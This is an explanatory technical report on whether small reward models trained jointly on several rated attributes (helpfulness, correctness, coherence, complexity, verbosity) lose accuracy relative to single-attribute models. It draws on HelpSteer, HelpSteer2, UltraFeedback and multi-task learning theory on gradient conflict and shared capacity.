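# Negative transfer when small reward models are trained jointly on attribute-labelled preference data

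## What is attribute-labelled preference data, and what counts as negative transfer?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers train it on judgements by people or by another AI system, then use it to train a language model such as a chatbot. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives that stand in for preferences that are hard to specify directly.

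Attribute-labelled preference data contains separate ratings for several attributes of a response, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Most reward models return one score per response, but a single model can learn to predict all of these ratings. This takes less compute than running one model per attribute, and learning about correctness may help the model judge helpfulness. But the attributes share nearly all of the model's weights, so the model may end up less accurate on some attribute than a model of the same size trained on that attribute alone. This loss is called negative transfer, and a gain is called positive transfer.

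### Why small reward models are in use

The reward model has to score every response that the language model produces in training, so the computation adds up. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and each run took 60 rounds of 1,024 responses, or about 61,000 responses to score. They normally used a reward model of 8 billion parameters (8B), but also tried 3B and 4B models. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the language model scored 80.3 with the 3B reward model and 81.3 with the 4B, against 79.4 with the 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, it scored 54.0 and 53.5 with the smaller reward models, against 61.2 with the 8B. Yin and colleagues conclude that a small reward model suffices, which the Arena-Hard results support better than the AlpacaEval 2 results do. All three reward models are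 small as the term is used here, meaning about 8B parameters or fewer.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced those reward models as part of a series ranging from 0.6B to 8B, all trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to a standard public test of whether reward models prefer the better response overall, lists the 3B model at 74.7 and the 4B model at 75.5, compared with 75.8 for an older 27B Skywork model. Size still matters on difficult material. In the RM-Bench scores that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, the 0.6B and 8B models with Qwen3 backbones get 90.3% and 91.9% on the easy portion but 54.8% and 70.1% on the hard one. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports even smaller models, with 400 million parameters, that compete with models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety but do worse on conversation.

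All these figures concern overall preference. None of them measures accuracy on a single attribute.

### HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 37,120 responses that NVIDIA collected. A 43B language model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated them on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness is the overall judgement. Correctness means that the response includes all the pertinent facts and no errors, and coherence means that it is consistent and clear. Complexity is intellectual depth, from what anyone with basic language competence could write to what takes an expert. Verbosity is the amount of detail. The annotators rated each response without comparing it to others.

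*HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes a smaller and cleaner successor to HelpSteer. The new dataset keeps the five attributes and the scale but has only two responses per prompt, 21,362 in all, from a wider range of models and some human writers. At least three annotators rated each response, compared with one in HelpSteer, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The team discarded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues used the multiple ratings to measure how far annotators agree, using a weighted form of Cohen's kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

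| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement (kappa), HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Helpfulness and correctness are close to being one attribute. In the original HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525), and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%. A model that learns correctness has therefore learned most of helpfulness too, so if joint training does harm, it is more likely to involve the weakly related attributes.

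The published correlations all involve helpfulness, so six of the ten attribute pairs have no reported value. The known correlations limit what the others can be. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and verbosity must lie between −0.28 and 0.39, so it could be mildly negative or mildly positive.

The agreement figures slightly overstate how consistently annotators rated the responses, because the team's last step was to remove the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. This raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.79 but barely changed it for complexity (0.42 to 0.43). Coherence scores average 3.64 out of 4, so most responses are near the top of the scale and there is little variation to learn from.

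*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is much larger, and its ratings come from OpenAI's GPT-4. It contains 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts, four for each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored the four responses to a prompt together and wrote a rationale for each score. Each response also received an overall score in a separate critique, and later users of the dataset often treat that score as a fifth attribute.

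To check GPT-4 as a judge, Cui and colleagues had three people compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback itself. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, where guessing between win, tie and loss would give 33%. The human annotators agreed with one another about as often, between 54.7% and 58.1%. These were overall comparisons, so they don't show whether GPT-4's honesty ratings, say, are as sound as its helpfulness ratings. The main text gives no correlations between the attribute ratings. Since GPT-4 produced all of them, a favourable overall judgment of a response could easily have raised several together.

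### One backbone, several heads

A reward model for several attributes has two parts. The backbone is a language model without its usual word-predicting output layer. It turns the prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $f_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the backbone's weights. Each attribute $k$ then has a head, a list of $d$ weights $w_k$, and the predicted rating is the weighted sum

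$$\hat r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top f_\theta(x,y).$$

Training minimises the squared error between predicted and actual ratings $r_k$, summed over the $K$ attributes and averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\hat r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y)\big)^2 .$$

A single-attribute model uses the same formula with only one term in the sum. With a backbone such as Mistral-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, ten heads hold about 41,000 of the model's roughly 7 billion weights. The attributes share all the other weights, so each attribute's error changes them during training. Gradient conflict occurs when the errors of two attributes would change the shared weights in opposite directions, and it is one possible cause of negative transfer.

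The more common way to train a reward model is the Bradley–Terry loss, which needs only to know which of two responses to the same prompt is better. With $s$ for the model's score, $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-))}} .$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss (0.31) as scores of 102 and 101. In the preprint of the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) conclude that Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within one prompt, whereas a predicted rating of 4 should mean the same for every prompt. Pairs also carry less information than ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, note that a pair with ratings of 1 and 5 gets the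 same label as a pair with ratings of 2 and 3.

The preprint also argues for joint training. A model trained only on which response people prefer can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, since longer responses are more helpful on average. Training it to predict verbosity as well should help it distinguish the two. This would be positive transfer, and it is plausible, but the passage doesn't compare the jointly trained model with one trained on helpfulness alone.

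### A model with ten outputs

The NVIDIA team trained reward models on these datasets at 13B, 70B and 340B, all above the size range of interest here. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller one from Mistral-7B on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback together. They used it for Directional Preference Alignment, a method that lets users set how much helpfulness and how much brevity they want from a chatbot. The reward model has ten heads, five for HelpSteer's attributes and five for UltraFeedback's, counting the overall score. They put all ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and kept the next-word prediction loss alongside the regression loss because they found that it improved accuracy.

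No response in the combined data has all ten ratings. A HelpSteer response has no honesty rating and an UltraFeedback response has no verbosity rating. The usual remedy is a switch in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)} \sum_{k=1}^{10} m_k \big(\hat r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y)\big)^2 ,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the response has a rating for attribute $k$ and 0 if it has none. Wang, Xiong and colleagues state this rule for ArmoRM, a later 8B reward model from largely the same group with 19 attributes from eight datasets. The project page for the ten-output model, RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024), points to the ArmoRM code as its training code, so the same rule very probably applied.

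Wang's release page for the model shows its output for a list of synonyms for "beautiful", taken from HelpSteer's validation set. On the original 0–4 scale, the model predicted 2.95 for helpfulness, 2.98 for correctness, 3.31 for coherence, 1.17 for complexity and 1.29 for verbosity. The annotator gave 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. The squared errors are 0.003, 0.0003, 0.47, 0.68 and 0.50, which sum to about 1.66. If this were a training example, nearly all of the change to the backbone would come from the errors on coherence, complexity and verbosity. The five UltraFeedback heads also make predictions for this response, but they add nothing to the loss because it has no UltraFeedback ratings. Training on it would therefore change the backbone those heads rely on without changing their own weights.

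Attributes in this model can therefore affect one another in two ways. Some, such as correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer, are ratings of the same responses. Others, such as verbosity and honesty, are never rated on the same response and interact only because two datasets, with different prompts and judges, train one backbone. The dataset with honesty ratings is also about seven times the size of HelpSteer. Even helpfulness, which both datasets rate, has one head for the human ratings and another for GPT-4's. Wang, Xiong and colleagues defend using separate heads in ArmoRM because the judges followed different rubrics.

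ArmoRM cannot show negative transfer between its attributes, because the kind discussed here requires shared weights that training can change. ArmoRM's backbone was frozen, and only its heads were fitted. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, treats these heads as 19 separate directions in the shared representation. With $\theta$ fixed, the loss splits into 19 independent regressions, so training the heads together or one at a time gives the same result.

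### The transfer gap

To measure the effect, let $A_k$ be the per-attribute accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model puts in the same order as the ratings for attribute $k$. Pairs with equal ratings have no order and drop out. The transfer gap is

$$\Delta_k = A_k^{\text{single}} - A_k^{\text{joint}} .$$

A positive gap means negative transfer on attribute $k$. Accuracy is a better basis for the gap than regression loss, because predictions with a lower loss can still put responses in the wrong order. Suppose that two responses have ratings of 3 and 2. Predictions of 2.4 and 2.5 have a lower loss than predictions of 4.5 and 3.5, but only the second pair puts the responses in the right order.

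The definition is only useful if both models share the same backbone, data and tuning. Published reward models differ in all of these, with large effects on their scores. On RewardBench 2, two Skywork-V2 models trained on the same data score 84.1 with a Llama 3.1 8B backbone and 78.4 with a Qwen3 8B backbone. An earlier Skywork model, also on Llama 3.1 8B but trained on older data, scores 73.1. Differences this large would hide a transfer gap of a few points, so comparing one team's joint model with another team's single-attribute model is not informative.

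Equal data means that the single-attribute model trains on the same responses, with the other ratings deleted. Equal tuning is harder to define. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates per backbone and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A joint model has one learning rate and one stopping point for all its attributes, while a single-attribute model can stop at the best point for its own attribute. Part of a measured gap may come from that compromise rather than from limits on what the shared weights can represent. A fair comparison uses the same search for both models and reports how the joint checkpoint was chosen.

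Here is a made-up case with three attributes and 500 test pairs for each.

| Attribute | Single-attribute accuracy | Joint accuracy | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 72% | 75% | −3 |
| Coherence | 64% | 68% | −4 |
| Verbosity | 80% | 76% | +4 |
| Average | 72% | 73% | −1 |

Joint training raises the average by a point, but on verbosity the joint model orders 380 pairs correctly, compared with 400 for the single-attribute model. For someone who wants the reward model to penalise long-winded answers, the gain on coherence doesn't make up for this loss. Overall benchmarks obscure such losses even more than averages do. To run its 340B model on RewardBench, HelpSteer2 had to combine the model's five outputs into one score, using weights found by search. Using the helpfulness output alone lowered the result by only 1.0%, so the other four outputs could have been considerably worse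 without much effect on the benchmark.

Whether a four-point gap is more than chance depends on how often the two models disagree. If only the single-attribute model is right on 45 of the 500 verbosity pairs and only the joint model is right on 25, the difference of 20 is about 2.4 standard errors, which is probably more than luck. If the counts are 85 and 65, the same difference is only 1.6 standard errors. HelpSteer2's validation set has about 530 pairs before ties are removed, so it is mostly too small to detect gaps of one or two points. Repeating the training with different random seeds would add another source of variation.

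Noisy ratings also make gaps look smaller than they are. If the ratings randomly put a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs in the wrong order, the measured gap is the true gap times $1-2\varepsilon$. With one pair in five wrong, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3. Gaps for coherence and complexity are the most susceptible to this, because HelpSteer2's annotators agreed least on those attributes.

Much of the research on negative transfer compares separate tasks (such as translation and question answering), separate datasets, or separate rating formats (such as scores and pairwise choices), rather than separate attributes. The effects of these differences are easy to confuse in the ten-output model. If it did worse on HelpSteer's verbosity than a model trained on verbosity alone, the cause might be the other four HelpSteer attributes or the quarter of a million UltraFeedback responses rated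 by GPT-4. Distinguishing the two would require a third model with the same backbone, trained on all five HelpSteer attributes but no UltraFeedback data.

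## How can learning one attribute make a model worse at another?

At each training step, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and moves the weights a short distance against it. In joint training, each attribute has its own gradient on the shared backbone weights, and the weights move against the sum of these gradients. That move can increase the loss on one of the attributes.

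### One step on the shared weights

Let $g_k$ be the gradient of attribute $k$'s loss on the backbone weights, and let $\eta$ be the step size. A joint step moves the weights by $-\eta\sum_j g_j$. If the step is small, the loss on attribute $k$ changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_k \approx -\eta\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_k\cdot g_j = -\eta\Big(\lVert g_k\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq k} g_k\cdot g_j\Big).$$

Attribute $k$'s own contribution is the squared length $\lVert g_k\rVert^2$, which always lowers its loss. Another attribute's gradient lowers that loss further if its inner product with $g_k$ is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define gradient conflict as the negative case.

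Suppose the backbone has only two weights, and two attributes have gradients $g_1=(3,1)$ and $g_2=(-1,0.5)$. Their inner product is $-3+0.5=-2.5$, so the gradients conflict. With a step size of 0.01, the losses change as follows.

| Step taken | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Against $g_1$ only | −0.100 | +0.025 |
| Against $g_2$ only | +0.025 | −0.0125 |
| Against the sum, $(2,\,1.5)$ | −0.075 | +0.0125 |

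The joint step raises the second loss by as much as a step on that loss alone would have lowered it. The summed loss still falls by 0.0625, so someone watching only that number would miss the problem.

A small joint step raises the second attribute's loss only if the cosine of the angle between the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ is below $-\lVert g_2\rVert/\lVert g_1\rVert$, so conflict alone is not enough. Here the cosine is −0.71 and the threshold is −0.35, so the second loss rises. If the two gradients had the same length, a small joint step could slow progress on both attributes but could not raise either loss, whatever the angle.

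In a reward model with regression loss, the inner product has a readable form. For a single response, let $e_k$ be the predicted minus the actual rating, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the backbone's output with respect to its weights. Then $g_k = 2e_kJ^\top w_k$, and

$$g_k\cdot g_j = 4\,e_k e_j\; w_k^\top JJ^\top w_j .$$

Two attributes therefore conflict on a response if their heads use the representation in similar ways but their errors have opposite signs, or if the heads use it in opposite ways and the errors have the same sign. For the list of synonyms discussed earlier, the ten-output model predicted ratings that were too low for coherence, complexity and verbosity. These errors have the same sign, so the three gradients agree wherever the heads are aligned. In practice, each gradient averages over a batch of responses, so an attribute's error on one response can also interfere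 with another attribute's error on a different response.

### When conflict does damage

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmful when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature, meaning that the slopes change quickly as the weights move. In the same example, with a step size of 0.1, the first-order formula gives a fall of 0.75 in the first loss and a rise of 0.125 in the second. If both losses have a curvature of 10 along the direction of the step, each ends up higher than the formula implies by $\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times10\times6.25\approx0.31$. The first loss then falls by only about 0.44 and the second rises by about 0.44, so the step improves one attribute and worsens the other without reducing the total loss. Yu and colleagues show a common optimiser, Adam, stalling at such a point in a two-weight problem, and find the same three conditions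 in a neural network that learns several tasks. Their remedy removes the conflicting part of each gradient by projection.

Gradients can also conflict because joint training is nearing a minimum. At a minimum of the joint loss, the attributes' gradients sum to zero, so any attribute whose own gradient is not zero must conflict with at least one other. The gradients may therefore agree for most of training and conflict only near the end, when the easy shared improvements have run out. *ORPG* (2026) describes a possible case, in which a language model learns from separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. The two gradients agreed on average through most of training in all four versions of the method, and in the full method conflicts appeared only late in training. The parallel is loose because these are the gradients of a language model, not a reward model.

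Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measure interference more directly. They update the shared weights for one task only, recompute another task's loss, and record the relative change. To first order, this is the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, multiplied by the step size and divided by the second task's loss. On Taskonomy, a collection of vision tasks on indoor scenes, grouping tasks by this measure gave 10.0% lower test loss than training all the tasks together. However, they note that even with simple quadratic losses, a better-scoring partner can leave a task with a higher loss than a worse-scoring one would.

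*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) found an even weaker link between conflict and test accuracy. The study split the image dataset CIFAR-100 into 20 small classification tasks, each with its own images, and trained three of them alongside varying sets of partner tasks. More conflict was associated with worse training behaviour, such as a sharper loss surface, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. On the fish classification task, accuracy was highest with the partners that conflicted most.

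Mueller and colleagues also used CelebA, which has 40 yes-or-no labels for each celebrity photograph. This is closer to attribute ratings because all the labels describe the same inputs. Joint training lowered performance by 2.73 points on blurriness and 1.20 on eyeglasses, but raised it by 5.30 on double chins and 4.75 on grey hair. Across their datasets, such differences appeared early in training, between joint and single-task models with the same training loss. So a failure to minimise the training loss can't fully explain them. It also follows that a count of gradient conflicts in a reward model would be poor evidence of negative transfer without the per-attribute accuracies.

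### Why interference needs shared trainable weights

As with ArmoRM, joint and separate training produce the same heads when the backbone is frozen. Its output $f(x,y)$ is then a fixed list of numbers for each response, and the joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1,\dots,w_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big(w_k^\top f-r_k\big)^2 .$$

Each head $w_k$ appears in only one term. Setting the gradient with respect to $w_k$ to zero gives

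$$w_k=\big(\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]\big)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[f\,r_k],$$

provided that the matrix has an inverse. No other attribute's ratings or head weights appear in the solution. Adding a separate penalty on the size of each head doesn't change this.

The result depends on the heads having no trainable weights in common. The attributes could interfere with each other again if they shared a trainable hidden layer between the backbone and the heads, or a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of trainable low-rank weights added to an otherwise fixed backbone. Training settings can also link the heads, for example if they all stop training at the same step before any has reached its minimum.

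Freezing the backbone removes this kind of negative transfer but makes the model worse at predicting preferences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained 2B reward models on 400,000 preference pairs. On held-out pairs, a model with a frozen backbone scored 63.8, compared with 72.1 when the backbone was trainable. With 40,000 training pairs, the scores were 63.9 and 68.8. These models predict overall preference with a single head, so the difference measures the loss from fixing the representation, not transfer between attributes.

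### Running out of capacity

If the shared part of the model is too small to fit every attribute well, even a perfect training algorithm must trade accuracy on some attributes for accuracy on others. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies this in a simplified model. A single matrix $B$ replaces the backbone and turns each input into $r$ numbers, and each of $K$ tasks has a linear head on top.

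If the shared matrix $B$ has at least as many columns as there are tasks ($r\geq K$), there is provably an optimum at which every task has exactly its single-task solution. The proof gives each task its own column of $B$, and the task's head uses only that column. At this optimum the tasks don't affect each other, so there is neither positive nor negative transfer.

If $r$ is smaller than $K$, the tasks have to share columns. Wu and colleagues solve the case where all tasks have the same inputs but different labels, as with attribute ratings. The best shared representation keeps the $r$ directions that account for most of the combined variation in the labels, much as principal component analysis does.

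Applying this to three HelpSteer2 attributes shows which of them would suffer. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and 0.06 with verbosity. The correlation between correctness and verbosity is unpublished, so 0.06 stands in for it here. Suppose also that the ratings have equal variance and that a linear model with enough dimensions could predict them perfectly. The share of each attribute's variance that the joint model captures is then:

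| Shared dimensions | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 2% |
| 2 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only one dimension, the model represents what helpfulness and correctness have in common and discards nearly all information about verbosity. This gives a lower summed loss than representing verbosity would, because one direction helps predict both helpfulness and correctness.

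Mistral-7B outputs 4,096 numbers and HelpSteer2 has five attributes, so by the same count a real backbone is far from this limit. But the theorem's implication that joint training could leave every attribute unchanged doesn't carry over, because a real backbone's output is not a linear function of its input. Capacity is more likely to be limited by the layers that compute the features than by the width of the final output. Wu and colleagues extend their argument to networks with one simple non-linearity, but the shared part must then be large enough to hold all the single-task models side by side. A 7B single-attribute model may use much of its backbone, so five of them could need anything from one backbone to five, depending on how many features they share. The theorem also shows only that a harmless optimum exists, and fine-tuning, which typically stops after a few passes over the data,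 may not reach it.

Wu and colleagues' own experiment shows that the simple count fails outside the linear case. They trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, on six sentence-classification tasks. The best joint model had a shared output of 100 numbers, far more than six, so by the linear rule joint training need not have changed accuracy. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 78.7% on classifying questions and from 91.5% to 89.5% on telling subjective from objective sentences. It rose on the other four tasks, by between 0.3 and 19.6 points. The largest gain was on one of two movie-review datasets drawn from the same source, so overlapping sentences may account for some of it. These were separate tasks with different texts, so the result doesn't show how large such effects would be between attributes of the same responses.

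Their theory of task similarity also provides little support for training attributes jointly. It bounds the error on a target task when the other task has plenty of data and the two tasks' true weight vectors are nearly parallel. With perfectly even input data, the theorem requires a cosine of at least 0.943 between these vectors, and the bound is smaller than the weight vector itself only above about 0.986. If the rating correlations stand in for the cosines, even helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 miss the condition, at 0.94. Rating noise lowers correlations, so the true cosine may be higher, but verbosity, at 0.06, is far below the threshold. Because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, missing them means only that the theorem gives no guarantee for these attributes.

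Wu and colleagues also find that two tasks with nearly parallel weights can still interfere if their inputs vary in different directions. This problem doesn't arise between attributes of the same responses, because their inputs are identical, but it can arise between attributes from different datasets, such as honesty in UltraFeedback and verbosity in HelpSteer. In *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) call divergence between datasets arguably the root of negative transfer, which is a reason to expect more negative transfer from mixing datasets than from adding attributes to a single dataset.

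### Large errors, noisy ratings and different learning speeds

A model can learn one attribute poorly because another has a larger loss. Squared error grows with the square of the rating scale, so an error of the same relative size counts 625 times as much on a scale from 0 to 100 as on one from 0 to 4. Putting all ratings on one scale, as in the ten-output model, removes this difference, but some attributes' ratings still vary more than others'. Most coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 are near 4, so a model that predicts about 3.6 for every response has a fairly low loss on coherence. Its coherence errors therefore add little to the joint gradient, even though it can't tell a coherent response from an incoherent one.

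Noise in one attribute's ratings can also make the model worse at another attribute, because the two share a backbone. Wu and colleagues describe two tasks with the same inputs and the same true weights, where only the second task's labels are noisy. When the tasks are trained together through one shared dimension, the noisy labels pull the representation away from the true weights, and giving the clean task more weight pulls it back. They tested a version of this on chest X-rays, which have up to 14 disease labels per image. After they randomised 20% of the labels for one disease, a method that reweights the losses beat equal weighting by 1.0 point on average over ten pairs of diseases. This suggests that the noise did some damage under equal weighting, but not much.

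Mueller and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training a classifier on half of a dataset of clothing pictures and adding the other half as a second task. The second task improved accuracy on the first when its labels were correct and reduced it when they were randomly shuffled. No attribute in HelpSteer2 is pure noise, but coherence and complexity, on which annotators agreed least, are the most likely to introduce noise into joint training.

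A model may also learn attributes at different speeds. Suppose that verbosity accuracy is 80% after 500 steps and falls to 78% by step 1,500 as the model starts to overfit, while correctness accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. Choosing the joint model's checkpoint by average accuracy would favor step 1,500, where the average is 76%, over step 500, where it is 75%. The chosen checkpoint would be two points worse on verbosity than a single-attribute model stopped at step 500, even if the two attributes never interfered with each other. Scoring every saved checkpoint on every attribute would reveal this. If the joint model also reached 80% on verbosity at step 500, the stopping rule would explain the whole gap.

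### What sharing gains

The same shared weights also produce positive transfer. A model that learns an attribute from a limited number of noisy ratings fits some of the noise, so its predictions would change if it were trained on a different sample. This part of its error is called variance. Ratings of a related attribute provide more evidence about what the two have in common, so sharing weights lowers the variance. But if the attributes differ, a forced compromise is wrong for both, however many ratings there are. This part of the error is called bias.

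Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, work out the balance for two linear regressions that share a single dimension. They prove that sharing always increases the bias and always reduces the variance. Let $V=\sigma^2p/(n-p)$ be the error, beyond unavoidable noise, of a model trained on the target task alone, where $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ the number of input features and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. Let $D^2$ be the expected squared distance between the two tasks' true weights. When the inputs of both tasks have the same distribution:

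- If $D^2\leq V$, sharing helps however large the other dataset is.
- If $D^2\geq (n/p)V$, sharing always hurts.
- Between these limits, sharing helps only if the other dataset is small enough.

In one of their simulations, $p=100$, $n=300$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, which puts the limits at 0.125 and 0.375. With 1,000 target examples instead of 300, the limits would fall to about 0.028 and 0.28. The more of its own ratings an attribute has, the more similar another attribute must be to help. Large datasets should therefore produce less positive transfer, though in this model that happens only because the sharing is forced. Yang and colleagues confirm that with two or more shared dimensions, the two tasks no longer affect each other.

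Their main results concern two separate datasets. For two attributes of the same responses, a simpler calculation brings out a further difficulty. Suppose that the joint model uses the average of the two single-attribute solutions for both attributes, and that the rating errors have correlation $c$. Its error on each attribute is

$$\tfrac14D^2+\tfrac{1+c}{2}V,$$

which is below $V$ only if $D^2<2(1-c)V$. With $V=0.125$, the limit is 0.25 if the rating errors are independent, but only 0.05 if their correlation is 0.8. An annotator who misunderstands a response will probably misjudge both its correctness and its helpfulness, so the second rating adds less information than it seems to. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback may have the same problem.

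Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a proof that joint training improves both an overall-preference head and a set of attribute heads. They use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights. Every additional rating adds information, so the estimated weights vary less and the predictions improve. But they assume that the model is large and well trained enough for its bias to be about zero, and negative transfer would appear as bias. They also assume, without measuring it, that the heads are positively correlated. The information gained depends on the square of an inner product between the gradients of the heads' predictions, so a negative inner product would add as much information as a positive one of the same size. The proof explains why joint training can help, but it cannot rule out harm in a model of limited size.

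Joint training can also cause both gains and losses on the same attribute. Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, measure the two separately in experiments that pair different image datasets and vary network size. Interference is the share of the single-task model's correct answers that the joint model gets wrong, and transfer is the share of its wrong answers that the joint model gets right. In the earlier made-up verbosity case, the single-attribute model was right on 400 of 500 pairs. The joint model got 45 of those 400 wrong and 25 of the other 100 right, so interference is 11% and transfer is 25%, although accuracy fell by four points. Two single-attribute models trained with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so both figures should be compared with that baseline.

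### Which attributes should suffer most

These arguments suggest that helpfulness and correctness should conflict less than any other pair of attributes in HelpSteer2, though none of the work above tests this. Their ratings nearly coincide, so a model will tend to make errors of the same sign on both and learn similar heads for them, which makes the inner product of their gradients positive. Sharing also introduces little bias, since the two attributes need almost the same features. Any gain in accuracy from joint training may be small, however, if their rating errors are strongly correlated.

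Verbosity and complexity should be more vulnerable to negative transfer. They have little in common with helpfulness, so they gain less from the shared evidence, and a backbone with too little capacity would reduce the summed loss more by favouring the attributes that overlap. But attributes with near-zero correlation don't necessarily conflict. If they depend on unrelated features, their gradients should be roughly perpendicular and neither should affect the other much. Harm would require too little capacity, much larger gradients from the other attributes, or a conflict that emerges after the model has learned general quality. The published correlations can't show whether such a conflict emerges, since they don't even establish whether correctness and verbosity are positively or negatively related.

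Complexity is probably more vulnerable than verbosity. A model can judge verbosity largely from the length of a response, which is easy to compute and should use little of the backbone's capacity. To judge complexity, it must estimate how much expertise a text requires, and the complexity ratings are noisier. For UltraFeedback, the gap should be small in either direction if GPT-4's ratings of the four attributes are as closely related as its scoring procedure suggests.

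## What do experiments on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback show?

A direct test of these predictions would train one small backbone on all of a dataset's attributes, train separate copies of it on each attribute alone, and compare the accuracies for each attribute. No such experiment on HelpSteer or UltraFeedback turned up in a search, although one may exist. The ten-output Mistral-7B model has no single-attribute counterparts, so its transfer gaps are unknown. Wang and colleagues still used it to score the helpfulness and verbosity of every response in UltraFeedback, which has no verbosity ratings to check those scores against.

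*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) describes the nearest published experiment that reports accuracy by attribute. It simulates users who choose between two UltraFeedback responses by one attribute only: helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model for each attribute and a mixed model on choices of all three kinds. They also trained a model that takes some of a user's earlier choices as input when scoring new responses for that user. The mixed model failed on all three attributes. The model given earlier choices improved as the number of choices increased, and with ten it matched the three single-attribute models.

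The mixed model fails because it has a single output and no information about which attribute a label refers to, so it must be wrong about one attribute whenever two of them favour different responses. This is not negative transfer in the sense used here, and a model with a head for each attribute doesn't have this problem. The model that takes earlier choices as input is more informative, because it shares weights across the attributes but can still distinguish them. It matched the dedicated models, which is evidence against a large loss from sharing, though a gap of a few points could still exist. The experiment also used pairwise choices instead of ratings, and the three attributes may amount to little more than two, since honesty and truthfulness were hard to separate.

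### One attribute or five, at 70B

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) directly compared training on one attribute with training on five, but their model was far larger than the small reward models this report covers. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2 with the regression loss, once with all five heads and once with only a helpfulness head. This is the right kind of comparison because the attributes are ratings of the same responses. They tested both versions on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse response in four categories. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores.

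| RewardBench category | Five attributes | Helpfulness only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (good against bad answers) | 95.0 | 97.2 | +2.2 |
| Chat-Hard (great against good answers) | 85.5 | 84.2 | −1.3 |
| Safety (refusing against complying) | 94.0 | 94.6 | +0.6 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 95.1 | 95.8 | +0.7 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 | +0.6 |

The overall difference comes entirely from Chat, since the changes in the other three categories cancel out. Chat has only 358 pairs, so 2.2 points is a net difference of eight pairs.

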